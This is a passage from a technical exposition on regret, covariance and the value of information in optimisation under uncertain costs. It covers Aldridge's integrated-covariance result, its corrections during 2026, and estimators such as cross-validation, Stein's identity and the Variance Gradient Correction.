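Suppose the chooser acts on the estimate ĉ when the true cost is c. Imagine the costs changing steadily from ĉ to c, so that at stage s, between 0 and 1, they are ĉ + s(c − ĉ). Compare a chooser who sticks with π(ĉ) throughout and one who chooses again at every stage. Both start with the bill v(ĉ). The bill of the chooser who sticks with π(ĉ) changes at the constant rate (c − ĉ)·π(ĉ). The other chooser's bill changes at the rate

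g(s) = (c − ĉ)·π(ĉ + s(c − ĉ)).

At s = 0 the two rates are equal. After that g(s) can only fall or stay the same, because decisions move against costs. By the end, the chooser who stuck with π(ĉ) pays the true cost of that decision, and the one who kept choosing pays v(c), the lowest possible. The difference between the two bills is the regret, so

regret = ∫₀¹ [g(0) − g(s)] ds = −∫₀¹ (c − ĉ)·[π(ĉ + s(c − ĉ)) − π(ĉ)] ds.

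The integral sign ∫ with limits 0 and 1 means the average over all stages s from 0 to 1.

The town's engineers estimated three designs at 92, 101 and 107 million dollars, but the true costs were 100, 96 and 100 million. As the costs move from the estimates to the truth, the first design rises by 8 million and the second falls by 5 million. They cross at s = 9/13, about 69% of the way, where both cost about 97.5 million. Until then the first design is cheapest, and both choosers pay the same. After that, one chooser keeps the first design while the other switches to the second, so the difference between their bills grows at 13 million per unit of s. Over the remaining 4/13 of the way it reaches 4 million, which is the town's regret.

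The decision in this example jumps from one design to another. Aldridge's proof allows for such jumps because it requires g to be monotone but doesn't require it to be continuous. On any short stretch of the path, the change in v is at most the length of the stretch times g at its start, and at least the length times g at its end. Cutting the path into N equal stretches and adding up these bounds gives an upper and a lower bound on the total change in v. The two differ by [g(0) − g(1)]/N, so they approach the same number as N grows.

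### Averaging over many cases

Now suppose the chooser acts on the mean μ of the uncertain costs. The expected regret is then the value of perfect information. Setting ĉ = μ in the formula for a single case and averaging over c removes the part that contains π(μ), because π(μ) is the same in every case and c − μ averages zero. What remains is minus the average of E[(c − μ)·π(c_s)] over s, where

c_s = μ + s(c − μ)

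is the cost vector with its uncertainty scaled down to a fraction s of the actual amount. The deviation of c_s from its mean is s(c − μ), so Cov(c_s, π(c_s)) is s times E[(c − μ)·π(c_s)]. Dividing by s gives Aldridge's result:

expected regret = −∫₀¹ Cov(c_s, π(c_s))/s ds.

The right-hand side is the integrated covariance, which is the covariance term per unit of noise, averaged as the uncertainty grows from zero to its actual size.

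Aldridge illustrates this with a single project whose net cost is equally likely to be anything between −2 and 1. The mean is −0.5, so a chooser who knows only the mean goes ahead. If the uncertainty is scaled by a factor s of 1/3 or less, the cost is never positive, so full knowledge would not change the decision and the covariance is zero. For larger s, the covariance term per unit of noise is 3/8 − 1/(24s²), which is 0.21 at s = 1/2 and 0.33 at s = 1. The average of this term over all s from 0 to 1 is 1/6. The expected regret calculated directly is also 1/6, because the project has a positive cost a third of the time and then loses 0.5 on average.

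The result needs few assumptions. Every cost vector must have a decision that attains the lowest cost, and the chooser must break ties by a fixed rule. Either the feasible set must be bounded and the costs must have a finite mean, or the costs must have a finite variance and the optimal decision must grow at most linearly with them. The costs can otherwise have any distribution and any correlations. The feasible set may have gaps, so the result covers whole-number and combinatorial problems, such as how many trucks to buy or which route to drive. But the total cost must be linear in the uncertain costs, and the chooser must know the feasible set, so the result does not cover problems with an uncertain budget or capacity.

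If the chooser has information x and acts on the conditional mean E[c | x], the same formula applies, with the covariance taken across cases with the same x. For any other estimate, including a biased one, the chooser can average the single-case formula.

Aldridge checked the formulas on a standard test problem, which is to find the lowest-cost route across a grid with 40 road segments and 70 possible routes. She used eight versions of the problem and two ways of predicting the costs, and drew a million cases for each of the 16 combinations. She approximated the integral with 50 steps, and it matched the directly calculated average regret to within about 0.02% in all 16. Because the formula is proved, the close match mainly shows that her code is correct and that 50 steps are enough.

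### The covariance as an upper bound

The integrated covariance requires the optimal decision at many levels of uncertainty. The plain covariance requires it only at the actual level, and it gives an upper bound on regret. Since g(s) never rises, the difference g(0) − g(s) is never negative and never exceeds g(0) − g(1). Its average over s is the regret, so

0 ≤ regret ≤ −(c − ĉ)·(π(c) − π(ĉ)).

The right-hand side is the covariance term for a single case, the error in the costs multiplied by the change in the decision, with a minus sign. Setting ĉ = μ and averaging over c gives the bound

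0 ≤ expected regret ≤ −Cov(c, π(c)).

In the single-project example, the covariance term is 1/3 and the expected regret is 1/6. For the town with three designs, the covariance term is 13 million and the regret is 4 million.

The other 9 million is the loss from the opposite mistake. Suppose the designs had really cost 92, 101 and 107 million, and the town had acted on the figures 100, 96 and 100. It would have built the second design for 101 million when it could have had the first for 92 million. The same is true in general:

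covariance term = loss from acting on ĉ when c is true + loss from acting on c when ĉ is true.

To check this, write the loss from acting on ĉ as

c·π(ĉ) + h(π(ĉ)) − c·π(c) − h(π(c)),

and the loss from acting on c as the same expression with c and ĉ exchanged. In the sum, the h terms cancel and the rest is −(c − ĉ)·(π(c) − π(ĉ)). Neither loss can be negative, which proves the bound a second time and shows that the slack in it is the loss from the opposite mistake.

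The proof using g(s) is Aldridge's, while the interpretation as two opposite mistakes follows easily from her definitions. She writes the slack as a residual. *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) had already derived this residual for linear costs by adding and subtracting a term in the definition of regret.

Geometrically, the cost of sticking with π(ĉ) is a straight line, or a plane if there are several costs, that touches the value function at ĉ. The regret is the height of this line above the value function at c. Mathematicians call this gap between a curve and its tangent a Bregman divergence. Its size usually depends on whether the tangent is drawn at ĉ or c, which is why the town would lose 4 million by one mistake and 9 million by the other.

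Adding the gaps in both directions gives a symmetrised Bregman divergence. For smooth convex functions, this sum equals the change in position multiplied by the change in slope, a standard result that *Accelerated Over-Relaxation Heavy-Ball Method* (2024) restates. Here the position is the cost and the slope of the value function is the optimal decision, so the product is the covariance term, apart from a sign change because the value function is concave. A better-known symmetrised Bregman divergence is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are; *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) gives it as an example.

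### What the covariance measures for unbiased estimates

For unbiased estimates scattered around a fixed truth, the average of the covariance term is the expected disappointment. Multiplying out the covariance term for a single case gives

(c − ĉ)·π(ĉ) − (c − ĉ)·π(c).

The first product is the disappointment. The second averages zero because π(c) is fixed and the errors average zero. In a single case, the covariance term can differ from the disappointment. The town's covariance term of 13 million is its disappointment of 8 million plus the 5 million by which the engineers overestimated the cost of the best design.

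Expected disappointment is therefore the expected regret plus the expected loss from the opposite mistake. The previous section showed that it is also the expected regret plus the Jensen gap, so the Jensen gap equals the expected loss from the opposite mistake. Both are the average amount by which the estimate of the truly best option falls short of the highest estimate. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, that amount was 0.22 standard deviations.

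The integrated covariance equals the Jensen gap in both of the previous section's cases. The expected regret equals this gap when true costs are scattered around a known mean. When unbiased estimates are scattered around the truth, the expected regret is the covariance term minus the gap.

The table applies this to the yes-or-no project. In both columns the fixed value lies σ above the break-even point, and the scatter around it is normal with standard deviation σ.

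| | True cost fixed, unbiased estimates scattered | Mean fixed, true costs scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance term | 0.242σ | 0.242σ |
| Integrated covariance | 0.083σ | 0.083σ |
| Expected disappointment | 0.242σ | 0 |
| Expected regret | 0.159σ | 0.083σ |

The covariances are the same in both columns, but the regret is nearly twice as large when the estimates are scattered. Simulating unbiased estimates around an assumed true cost and putting them into Aldridge's integral gives 0.083σ. The regret is the covariance term minus this figure.

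## Why does the shape of the decision rule matter?

The covariance term is only an upper bound on regret, and two choosers with the same covariance term can have very different regrets. Suppose the net cost of producing a batch of goods is equally likely to be −1 or +1 million dollars. One factory must make the whole batch or nothing. A second factory can make any fraction z of the batch, but pays a penalty of (z − ½)² million dollars if it makes more or less than half. In either factory, a manager who knows the net cost makes the full batch when it is −1 million and nothing when it is +1 million. The covariance term is therefore 0.5 million dollars in both factories.

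A manager who knows only that the mean cost is zero breaks even on average in either factory. Knowing the actual cost saves the first factory 1 million half the time, or 0.5 million on average. The second factory pays a penalty of 0.25 million whenever it runs at full capacity or stands idle, so knowing the cost saves it only 0.25 million on average, and its regret is half that of the first factory.

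The factories differ in how they respond to smaller changes in cost. If the net cost could only be −0.1 or +0.1 million, the first factory would still switch between the whole batch and none of it, while the second would move between 55% and 45%. The plain covariance depends only on the decisions at the actual level of uncertainty, but regret depends on the decisions at every lower level too.

### The covariance profile

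Aldridge describes this response with the covariance profile, which is the covariance term per unit of noise when the uncertainty has a fraction s of its actual size:

γ(s) = −Cov(c_s, π(c_s))/s.

When the chooser acts on the mean cost, the expected regret is the average height of this profile between s = 0 and s = 1. The plain covariance term is the profile's height at s = 1. The ratio of the regret to the covariance term therefore measures how early decisions start to respond as the uncertainty grows. The ratio is 1 for the first factory, whose profile is flat at 0.5, and ½ for the second, whose profile rises from zero as s/2.

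Because the profile never falls as s grows, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The ratio is at least ½ if the profile is concave, rising quickly and then levelling off. It is at most ½ if the profile starts at zero and is convex, staying low at first and then climbing. The ratio is exactly 1 only if the profile is flat, so that the slightest uncertainty produces the full response.

The profile also shows how regret depends on the amount of uncertainty. If every deviation from the mean shrank to a fraction t of its size, the regret would be the area under the profile up to t. The covariance term is therefore the rate at which regret grows at the actual level of uncertainty. A 1% increase in uncertainty raises regret by about 1% when the ratio is 1, about 2% when it is ½, and about 5% when it is 0.2. These figures compare problems with the same mean cost. A better forecast would also move the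 mean, so they do not directly give the value of a forecast.

### Why an affine rule gives exactly one half

The second factory's rule is affine: its output falls by the same amount for each extra dollar of cost. With several costs, an affine rule has the form π(c) = Ac + b, where the matrix A holds the fixed rates of response and b is a fixed decision. At the scaled-down cost c_s, this rule gives

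π(c_s) = π(μ) + sA(c − μ).

The first part, π(μ), is the same in every case, so it adds nothing to the covariance. The second part is proportional to s. The profile is therefore a straight line from zero, γ(s) = sγ(1), and its average height is half its final height:

expected regret = ½ × covariance term.

Aldridge needs only a finite variance for this result. The costs can be skewed, discrete or heavy-tailed, and the ratio is still one half.

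The same calculation works in a single case, with any estimate ĉ in place of the mean. The regret is then −½(c − ĉ)·A(c − ĉ), which is half the covariance term for that case. The other half is the loss from the opposite mistake, acting on c when ĉ is true, because swapping c and ĉ doesn't change the formula.

Affine rules arise mainly in quadratic programs, where the known part of the cost is

h(z) = (λ/2) z·Qz.

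Here λ is a positive number and Q is a matrix that makes the penalty positive for every z other than zero. If there are no constraints, the total cost is lowest where its slope is zero, at c + λQz = 0. The decision rule is therefore π(c) = −Q⁻¹c/λ, and

expected regret = tr(Q⁻¹Σ)/(2λ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the costs and tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single cost of variance σ² and Q = 1, this is σ²/(2λ). A steeper penalty lowers regret because it makes the decision respond less.

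Equality constraints, such as a budget that the chooser must spend in full, keep the rule affine. The optimal decision solves a set of linear equations, so it still changes linearly with the costs. The regret is again half the covariance term, although the constraint changes the matrix A.

### What half the covariance means for an investor

The best-known quadratic program with an equality constraint is Markowitz's portfolio problem from 1952. An investor divides a fund among d assets to maximise the expected return minus λ/2 times the variance of the return. The weights must add up to 1 but may be negative, and a negative weight means selling the asset short. The cost of an asset is its expected return with the sign reversed, and Q is the covariance matrix of the returns.

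Suppose the investor knows this covariance matrix but has to estimate the expected returns by averaging T years of data. The errors in the averages then have the same covariance matrix as a year's returns, divided by T. The two matrices cancel in the formula for regret, and the budget removes one free choice, which leaves

expected regret = (d − 1)/(2λT).

With 11 assets, a λ of 5 and 10 years of data, the expected loss is 10 percentage points a year of risk-adjusted return. Because the estimates are unbiased, the expected disappointment equals the whole covariance term, 20 percentage points. Half of that is real loss, and the other half is the average amount by which the estimated optimum overstates the best a fully informed investor could achieve.

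These losses can exceed the whole gain from optimising. A portfolio with equal weights ignores the estimated returns and so has no disappointment on average. In this example it does better than the optimised portfolio if it falls short of the true optimum by less than 10 points a year. Paulsen and Söhl (2016), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, compared the two approaches on 10 industry portfolios. Equal weights did better when the investor estimated returns from 5 or 10 years of data, but not from 2 years or less. They think trends over these shorter periods were strong enough to outweigh the estimation error, though the short-period result came mainly from the first half of their data.

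They call the two halves of disappointment "noise fit", which is the Jensen gap, and "estimation error", which is regret. They connect this split to the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard score for choosing among statistical models that penalises every fitted parameter. Correcting for estimation error alone needs half the Akaike penalty, because the other half corrects for noise fit.

Least squares shows the same split because it also has a quadratic penalty. In the earlier example of a straight line through 20 points, the fitted line has an average squared error of 0.9 on its own data and 1.1 on new data. The true line would have an error of 1.0 on either. The fitted line therefore looks better than it is by 0.2, of which 0.1 is regret (1.1 − 1.0) and 0.1 is noise fit (1.0 − 0.9).

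The rule of one half no longer holds under inequality constraints. If the investor may not sell short, further bad news about an asset does not change its weight once that weight reaches zero. The decision rule is then piecewise affine, with a kink wherever a weight reaches its limit. If small errors change decisions freely and only large errors push them to their limits, the profile levels off and the ratio rises above one half.

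### Why linear costs lead to jumps

If h is zero, so that the total cost is purely linear, an affine rule cannot respond to costs at all. Take a single cost and suppose the optimal rule is π(c) = ac + b. The lowest total cost is then

v(c) = cπ(c) = ac² + bc,

which has slope 2ac + b. But the slope of the value function equals the optimal decision, ac + b. The two agree over a range of costs only if a is zero. Aldridge proves the same for any number of costs, provided they can vary in every direction. Under a purely linear objective, an affine rule is therefore constant, and both its covariance term and its regret are zero.

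When the objective is linear, the optimal decision depends only on relative costs. If the price of every route across a city doubles, the cheapest route stays the cheapest. A rule that set the decision in proportion to costs would change it when they all doubled, so the rule could not be optimal. As costs change, the optimal decision typically stays the same over a range of costs and then jumps.

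The decision rule has one such jump for the project whose net cost is uniformly distributed between −2 and 1. The feasible set is Z = [0, 1], so the chooser could carry out part of the project, but the best decision is always 1 when the cost is negative and 0 when it is positive. At the mean cost of −0.5, the chooser carries out the whole project. The expected regret is then 1/6, and the covariance term is 1/3.

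The difference between the two is the residual. In general,

expected regret = covariance term − R − H,

where

R = μ·(E[π(c)] − π(μ)) and H = E[h(π(c))] − h(π(μ)).

R is the change in linear cost, evaluated at the mean, when the average of the fully informed decisions replaces the decision for the mean. H is the corresponding change in the known part of the cost, which is zero for the project. A fully informed chooser goes ahead two thirds of the time, so R = −½ × (2/3 − 1) = 1/6. The opposite mistake, acting on a random draw when the true cost is −0.5, loses the same amount on average, because the chooser turns down a saving of 0.5 a third of the time.

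When the decision rule is affine, the average decision equals the decision for the average cost, so R is zero and H accounts for the missing half. In the second factory, average output stays at half capacity, but the average penalty rises from zero to 0.25 million.

### How far a decision is from changing

If the uncertainty about the project's cost were at most a third of its actual size, the project would be worth doing even in the worst case. Aldridge calls this fraction the decision-stability margin, s*. It is the largest fraction of the actual uncertainty at which the covariance profile is still zero.

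The margin tightens the bound on regret. The profile is zero up to s* and never higher than the covariance term after that, so

expected regret ≤ (1 − s*) × covariance term.

For the project, the bound falls from 1/3 to 2/9, compared with an actual regret of 1/6.

Although this rule jumps, with these numbers its ratio happens to be exactly ½, the same as for an affine rule. For a yes-or-no project with a uniformly distributed cost, the ratio is (1 − s*)/(1 + s*), so it depends on how far the mean lies from break-even relative to the spread of the costs. The table varies the mean and keeps the width of the range at 3.

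| Range of the cost | Mean | Stability margin s* | Covariance term | Expected regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| −2 to 1 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| −2.5 to 0.5 | −1 | 2/3 | 0.208 | 0.042 | 0.2 |

From the first row to the last, the covariance term falls by less than half, but the regret falls by almost 90%. A chooser who treated the covariance term as the regret in the last row would overstate the value of perfect information by a factor of five.

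The effect of reducing the uncertainty also varies. Halving it around the same mean halves the regret in the first row, but cuts the regret in the second row from 1/6 to 1/48, an eighth of its original value. An affine rule has the same ratio as the second project, but its regret would fall only to a quarter of its original value. The ratio describes the effect of a small change in uncertainty, while the effect of a large change depends on the whole profile.

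With several options, the distance to the nearest point where the best choice changes plays the same role. Suppose a town expects two bridge designs to cost 92 and 101 million dollars, and each cost may independently turn out up to 9 million higher or lower. In the worst case, the first cost rises by 9 million and the second falls by 9 million, which changes the difference between them by 18 million. The expected gap is 9 million, so the margin is 9/18, or one half. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues describe the same geometry for linear programs, where "walls" separate the cost vectors for which different decisions are best. An error causes no regret unless it moves the costs across a wall, and then the regret is at most proportional to the size of the error.

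The margin is less useful for costs without a fixed range, such as normally distributed ones, because a tiny fraction of cases can always cross a wall. For example, the margin is zero for a project whose mean cost is one standard deviation σ below break-even. But when the uncertainty is cut to a third, the cost is positive in only about 1 in 740 cases, and the profile is 0.004σ, compared with 0.242σ at full uncertainty. The ratio for this project is 0.34. A profile that stays close to zero can therefore keep regret well below the covariance term even without a positive margin.

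### How the claim changed during 2026

Before Aldridge used the integrated covariance, the May 2026 version of *Regret Equals Covariance* claimed that regret equals the plain covariance for linear programs whose costs have a continuous distribution. The decision rule of a linear program is constant within each region of cost vectors, and the boundaries between regions have zero probability, so the rule is flat at almost every cost vector. From this she concluded that the residual R is zero.

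A rule can be flat almost everywhere and still jump between regions, so the conclusion does not follow. The uniform-cost project meets the claim's conditions, but its regret is only half its covariance term. The argument would also imply that there is no regret to explain, because a rule that never changed would have zero covariance.

In the paper's own simulations of a linear program, using 5,000 cost vectors, the covariance settled at 701 and the directly calculated regret at 606, a gap of 13.57%. Aldridge attributed the gap to the finite number of simulations. The residual is a better explanation, because more simulations would not remove the gap, and the ratio of regret to covariance, 0.86, is well within the possible range for a linear program.

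In a quadratic program with 20 variables and 15 constraints, the covariance was 7.73 and the regret was 5.33, which is 31% lower. This test left the quadratic penalty out of the regret. Without that penalty, regret equals covariance whenever the decision rule is affine, so the gap probably arose because inequality constraints made the rule non-affine.

A third test packed items into a knapsack with a weight limit, and the reported error was 132%. Just under half of that error comes from a mismatch of signs, because the paper compares a regret of −0.430 with a covariance of 1.327. If the signs are ignored, the error is still 68%, because the regret is 0.32 times the covariance.

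A revision dated 29 September 2026 withdrew the claim about linear programs and used the uniform-cost project as a counterexample. But it gave the project's regret as 1/2, which comes from adding the residual of 1/6 to the covariance term of 1/3 instead of subtracting it. The correct regret is 1/6. The revision's general upper bound, the largest possible decision times the standard deviation of the cost, is 0.87 for this project, so both values satisfy it and the bound doesn't reveal the error.

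The September revision also kept the error about quadratic programs. It correctly showed that R is zero for an affine rule, but it counted only the linear part of the cost and so left out H. For a single cost with Q = 1, this gives a regret of σ²/λ. Responding to the true cost reduces the linear part by that amount on average, but it also raises the penalty by σ²/(2λ), so the true regret is σ²/(2λ), half the revision's figure.

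The revision also withdrew the claim that the covariance could guide the training of models that predict costs. Training usually relies on a gradient, which measures how the model's score changes with a small change in each parameter. The covariance between the true costs and the decisions that are optimal for them does not depend on the model, so it has no such gradient. Aldridge writes that the earlier statement "does not follow from anything established here and is retracted".

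One experiment in the paper trained a model to predict costs on a small road grid and compared three ways of choosing the best stage of training, one of which used the covariance. All three choices scored 1.2384 on the test data. The test score was the covariance between true costs and their optimal decisions, so any model would have received the same score, however badly it predicted.

*Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, from November 2026, corrects these results. Aldridge includes the penalty in the regret, which gives one half for affine rules, and replaces the plain covariance with the integral for linear programs. She also recalculates the regret for the uniform-cost project as 1/6.

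### The ratio in the November experiments

Aldridge measured how the ratio varies across seven kinds of problem, each with eight cost distributions, drawing 20,000 cost vectors every time. Some distributions were skewed, heavy-tailed, discrete or two-peaked. Most of the problems had 10 uncertain costs, and the route problem had 40.

| Problem | Ratio of regret to covariance term |
|---|---|
| Quadratic, no constraints | 0.500 |
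| Quadratic, budget only | 0.500 |
| Quadratic, budget and no short sales | 0.550–0.705 |
| Linear, one unit to divide among ten options (simplex) | 0.410–0.791 |
| Linear, feasible set built from 40 random points (polytope) | 0.384–0.719 |
| Shortest route across a grid | 0.383–0.760 |
| Linear, each amount between −1 and 1, mean on a boundary | 0.989–0.995 |

In the two affine problems, the ratio of regret to covariance was 0.500 to three decimals under every distribution, as proved. In the simplex, polytope and shortest-route problems, the ratio varied by a factor of nearly two even though the feasible set stayed the same. Someone who knows only that a problem is linear therefore cannot calculate regret by multiplying the covariance by a fixed factor.

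In the last problem, Aldridge placed the mean of every cost exactly where the best decision switches, so that the smallest deviation changes the decision. The ratio should then be 1. It was slightly lower, probably because she set the switching points at the true means but measured regret around the sample means, which differ a little.

In the second set of experiments, a traveller uses predicted costs to choose a route across the 40-segment road grid described earlier, a benchmark that Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) introduced in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. Five observable features, such as weather or time of day might be, help to predict the cost of each road segment. In the version that Aldridge used, the cost of segment j is

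[(uⱼ + 3)^deg + 1] × εⱼ,

where uⱼ is a weighted sum of the features and εⱼ is a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The power deg runs from 1 to 8, and higher powers make the costs more nonlinear in the features.

She compared two predictors, using a million draws for each power. The calibrated predictor uses the true conditional mean of every cost. The other is a straight line fitted by least squares to 1,000 earlier cases, and it has the wrong form for every power above 1.

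| Power | Regret, calibrated predictor | Ratio | Regret, least squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.89 | 0.71 | 3.92 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 6.37 | 0.58 | 6.54 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 37.51 | 0.52 | 49.08 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 383 | 0.53 | 720 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 5,462 | 0.56 | 14,849 | 0.41 |

With the calibrated predictor, the ratio falls from 0.71 to about one half and then rises slightly. It can be near one half even though every route choice is a jump, because these figures average over many cases with different predicted costs. The same happens with the yes-or-no project if its predicted cost varies smoothly across cases, and much more widely than the remaining errors. Doubling the errors then moves about twice as many cases across break-even, so the average response grows in proportion to the noise, as it does with an affine rule, and the ratio approaches one half. For the same reason, about half of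 the expected disappointment is real loss for a firm that considers many varied projects.

The higher ratio at power 1 fits this explanation. At that power, the features shift a typical segment's cost by a standard deviation of only about 0.7, compared with about 1.2 for the random factor. The routes have similar predicted costs, so many cases are near-ties, where even a little noise changes the best route. At power 4, predicted costs differ much more between segments, and near-ties matter less.

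Near-ties also affect how fast a chooser's regret falls as the predictions improve. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves that regret can fall significantly faster, as data accumulate, when a method first predicts the costs and then optimises on the predictions than when it trains a model directly on the quality of its decisions. The proof relies on the fact that no single problem has arbitrarily many near-ties.

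With the least-squares predictor, the ratio falls steadily from 0.71 to 0.41. At power 8 the regret is 14,849, which is 2.7 times that of the calibrated predictor, so 9,387 of it comes from predicting badly with the information available. Aldridge suggests that the predictor's biased errors add more to the covariance term than to the loss. The figures at power 8 are consistent with this. The covariance term is 36,371, and the loss from acting on the predicted costs accounts for only 14,849 of it. The other 21,522 is what the opposite mistake, acting on the true costs when the predicted ones are correct, would lose on average.

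## How can the loss be estimated from data?

The formulas for disappointment and regret use the true costs, which the chooser does not know. The chooser has the data behind the estimates, but has already used them to make the decision. If the town checks its choice of bridge design against the engineers' estimates of 92, 101 and 107 million dollars, the first design will again look 9 million cheaper than the next. This check will always favour the chosen design, because the town chose it for having the lowest estimate.

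To get around this, the chooser can either test the decision on data not used to select it, or estimate how much the original data overstate the decision's performance and subtract that amount.

### Holding data back

Sample splitting selects a decision with one part of the data and estimates its value with the rest. The estimate is right on average, but it applies to a decision made with only part of the data. If the chooser then decides again using all the data, the estimate doesn't apply to the new decision, which is usually better.

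Cross-validation wastes less data than a single train-test split. It divides the data into K equal parts. For each part, it selects a decision using the other parts and evaluates that decision on the part left out. The estimate is the average of the K evaluations. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single observation.

Cross-validation works well for the newsvendor with 30 days of sales records. Iyengar and colleagues prove that K-fold cross-validation gives pessimistic estimates. For a problem like this one, the error by their formula is about the regret divided by K − 1. The newsvendor's regret is 3.7, so five-fold cross-validation would understate the profit by about 0.9 and leave-one-out by about 0.1. Estimating the profit from the same data used to choose the order overstates it by 7. Cross-validation takes more computing time, however, since leave-one-out requires solving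 the problem 30 more times.

*Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy* (Portugaly and Pfeiffer, 2018) adapts the idea to randomised trials. Suppose a company gives a new feature to a random half of its customers and uses the results to decide which customers should have it. Portugaly and Pfeiffer draw many random samples of customers, fit a rule to each sample, and decide about each customer using only the rules fitted to samples without that customer. The decision cannot depend on whether that customer got the feature in the trial, and they prove that their estimate of the decisions' combined benefit is unbiased. Leaving a customer out does little harm if many similar customers remain in the data.

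### A hundred projects with three observations each

Holding data back does much more harm when each unknown quantity has only a few observations. Gupta and colleagues designed their example of 100 projects, 14 worth 1 each and 86 worth −1 each, to show this. With three observations per project, the accepted projects together appear to be worth 18.36 on average, but their actual value averages 2.97. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates their value at −1.86. Someone who believed that estimate would accept no projects and forgo the 2.97.

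The formulas for a yes-or-no project explain the error. Each observation has an error variance of 2, so the average of m observations has an error variance of 2/m. Every wrong decision costs 1 compared with the best possible total of 14, which gives

expected true value = 14 − 100Φ(−√(m/2)).

Adding the expected disappointment gives the in-sample value.

| Observations per project | Expected in-sample value | Expected true value |
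|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.96 | −9.98 |
| 2 | 22.33 | −1.87 |
| 3 | 18.36 | 2.97 |
| 9 | 14.29 | 12.31 |
| 10 | 14.20 | 12.73 |

With three observations, leave-one-out cross-validation selects projects using two and values them using the third. It therefore accurately estimates the value of selecting with two observations (−1.87, second row), but the chooser needs the value of selecting with all three (2.97, third row). With ten observations, the estimate would be only about 0.4 too low. The values in the in-sample column rise as the number of observations falls, even though the actual value of the selected projects falls.

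More projects would not help. With 10,000 projects in the same proportions, every figure in the table would be 100 times larger, but cross-validation would still give the wrong sign, because leaving out one observation in three still removes a third of what the chooser knows about each project. Gupta and colleagues call this the small-data, large-scale regime. One of their examples is a shop that sets a separate price for each of many customer types but has few sales to some of them. Waiting for more data may not help if conditions change in the meantime. *Linear quasi-shrinkage estimator for high-dimensional optimization with linear constraints* (2024) warns that bootstrapping, like cross-validation, may become unreliable with very small samples.

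Gupta and colleagues' correction gives 2.95, almost exactly the true value. It uses all three observations both to select the projects and to value them.

### Estimating the covariance without the truth

For unbiased estimates, expected disappointment is minus the covariance between estimated costs and decisions. This covariance seems to require the true cost, because it multiplies the decision by the error ĉ − c. If the errors are normal, an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein removes that requirement. For a single cost whose estimate has error variance σ²,

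Cov(ĉ, π(ĉ)) = σ² × E[π′(ĉ)],

where π′ is the sensitivity of the decision, meaning the rate at which it changes as the estimate changes. The chooser can calculate the sensitivity from the estimate alone.

The proof uses one integration by parts. The normal density p of the estimate satisfies (x − c)p(x) = −σ²p′(x). The average of (ĉ − c)π(ĉ) is therefore −σ² times the integral of π(x)p′(x), which equals σ² times the integral of π′(x)p(x). With several independent errors, the chooser multiplies each error's variance by the sensitivity of the matching component of the decision to its own estimated cost, then adds the results.

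For an affine decision rule, the sensitivity of the decision to the estimated cost is a known constant. For example, with a single cost and the penalty λz²/2, minimising ĉz + λz²/2 gives the decision z = −ĉ/λ. The sensitivity is therefore −1/λ, and the expected disappointment is σ²/λ, whatever the true cost.

The same step works for fitted models. In the earlier example of a straight line through 20 points, the gap in squared error between new and old data was 2/20 times the sum of the covariances between observations and fitted values. By Stein's identity, each covariance is the noise variance times how much the fitted value moves when its observation rises by 1. For a straight line, these movements add up to 2, the number of coefficients, so with a noise variance of 1 the gap is 0.2, as before. Statisticians call such corrections covariance penalties, after Efron's 1986 work, and the methods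 in the rest of this section developed from them.

Yes-or-no decisions are harder to handle because the sensitivity is zero at every estimate except the one where the decision switches. A chooser who measured it at the observed estimates would conclude that there was no disappointment. But the average sensitivity also includes the jump at the switching point, which counts in proportion to the probability density of the estimate there. So for the 100 projects, expected disappointment is σ² times the density of each project's estimate at zero, summed over all the projects.

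The chooser can estimate that density by counting near-ties. On average, 11.6 of the 100 projects have an estimate between −0.25 and 0.25. Dividing by the window's width of 0.5 gives a density of 23.3, and multiplying that by the error variance of 2/3 gives 15.5. The true figure is 15.39, and the calculation used no true values.

In a single data set the count will often be several projects too high or too low. This gives the correction a standard deviation of about 4.3, which is more than the 2.97 that the chooser is trying to detect. With 10,000 projects the correction would be 100 times larger but its standard deviation only 10 times larger, so the relative error would fall to a tenth. Cross-validation, by contrast, did not benefit from more projects.

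The correction is also proportional to the assumed error variance. A chooser who overstated that variance by 20% would subtract about 18.5 instead of 15.4 and conclude that the selected projects had slightly negative value.

### The Variance Gradient Correction

In 2021, Gupta and Rusmevichientong proposed a correction based on Stein's identity. This correction can change abruptly when the decision rule changes slightly, much as the count above changes when a project enters or leaves the window. The Variance Gradient Correction, a later method by Gupta and colleagues, avoids these jumps by using the value function, which is continuous even where decisions jump.

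The method uses the fact that the slope of the value function in each cost is the chosen amount of that component. If the error in one estimated cost grew by a small fraction t, the lowest estimated cost would change by about t times the error times the chosen amount. Dividing this change by t and adding up the results for all costs would give the disappointment with its sign reversed.

The chooser cannot enlarge an error without knowing it, but can imitate the effect. Making a normal error larger by a fraction t raises its variance from σ² to (1 + t)²σ². Adding fresh normal noise with variance (2t + t²)σ² to the estimate raises the variance by the same amount, so the lowest estimated cost has the same average either way. Write δⱼ for the fresh noise and eⱼ for the list with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The estimate is then

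estimated disappointment = Σⱼ {v(ĉ) − E[v(ĉ + δⱼeⱼ)]}/t,

where the expectation is over the fresh noise only, so the chooser can compute it by simulation. No term is negative, because v is concave.

For the 100 projects, this is like counting near-ties, except that a project counts for less the further its estimate is from zero. With t = 0.1, a project whose estimate is exactly zero adds about 1.5 to the correction, while one whose estimate is 1 or −1 adds only 0.004. The total correction averages 16.5, compared with the true 15.39. Cutting t to 0.01 lowers the average to 15.5 but raises the correction's standard deviation from about 3 to about 6. Gupta and colleagues reduce the bias in their experiments by using a more accurate, second-order version of the formula.

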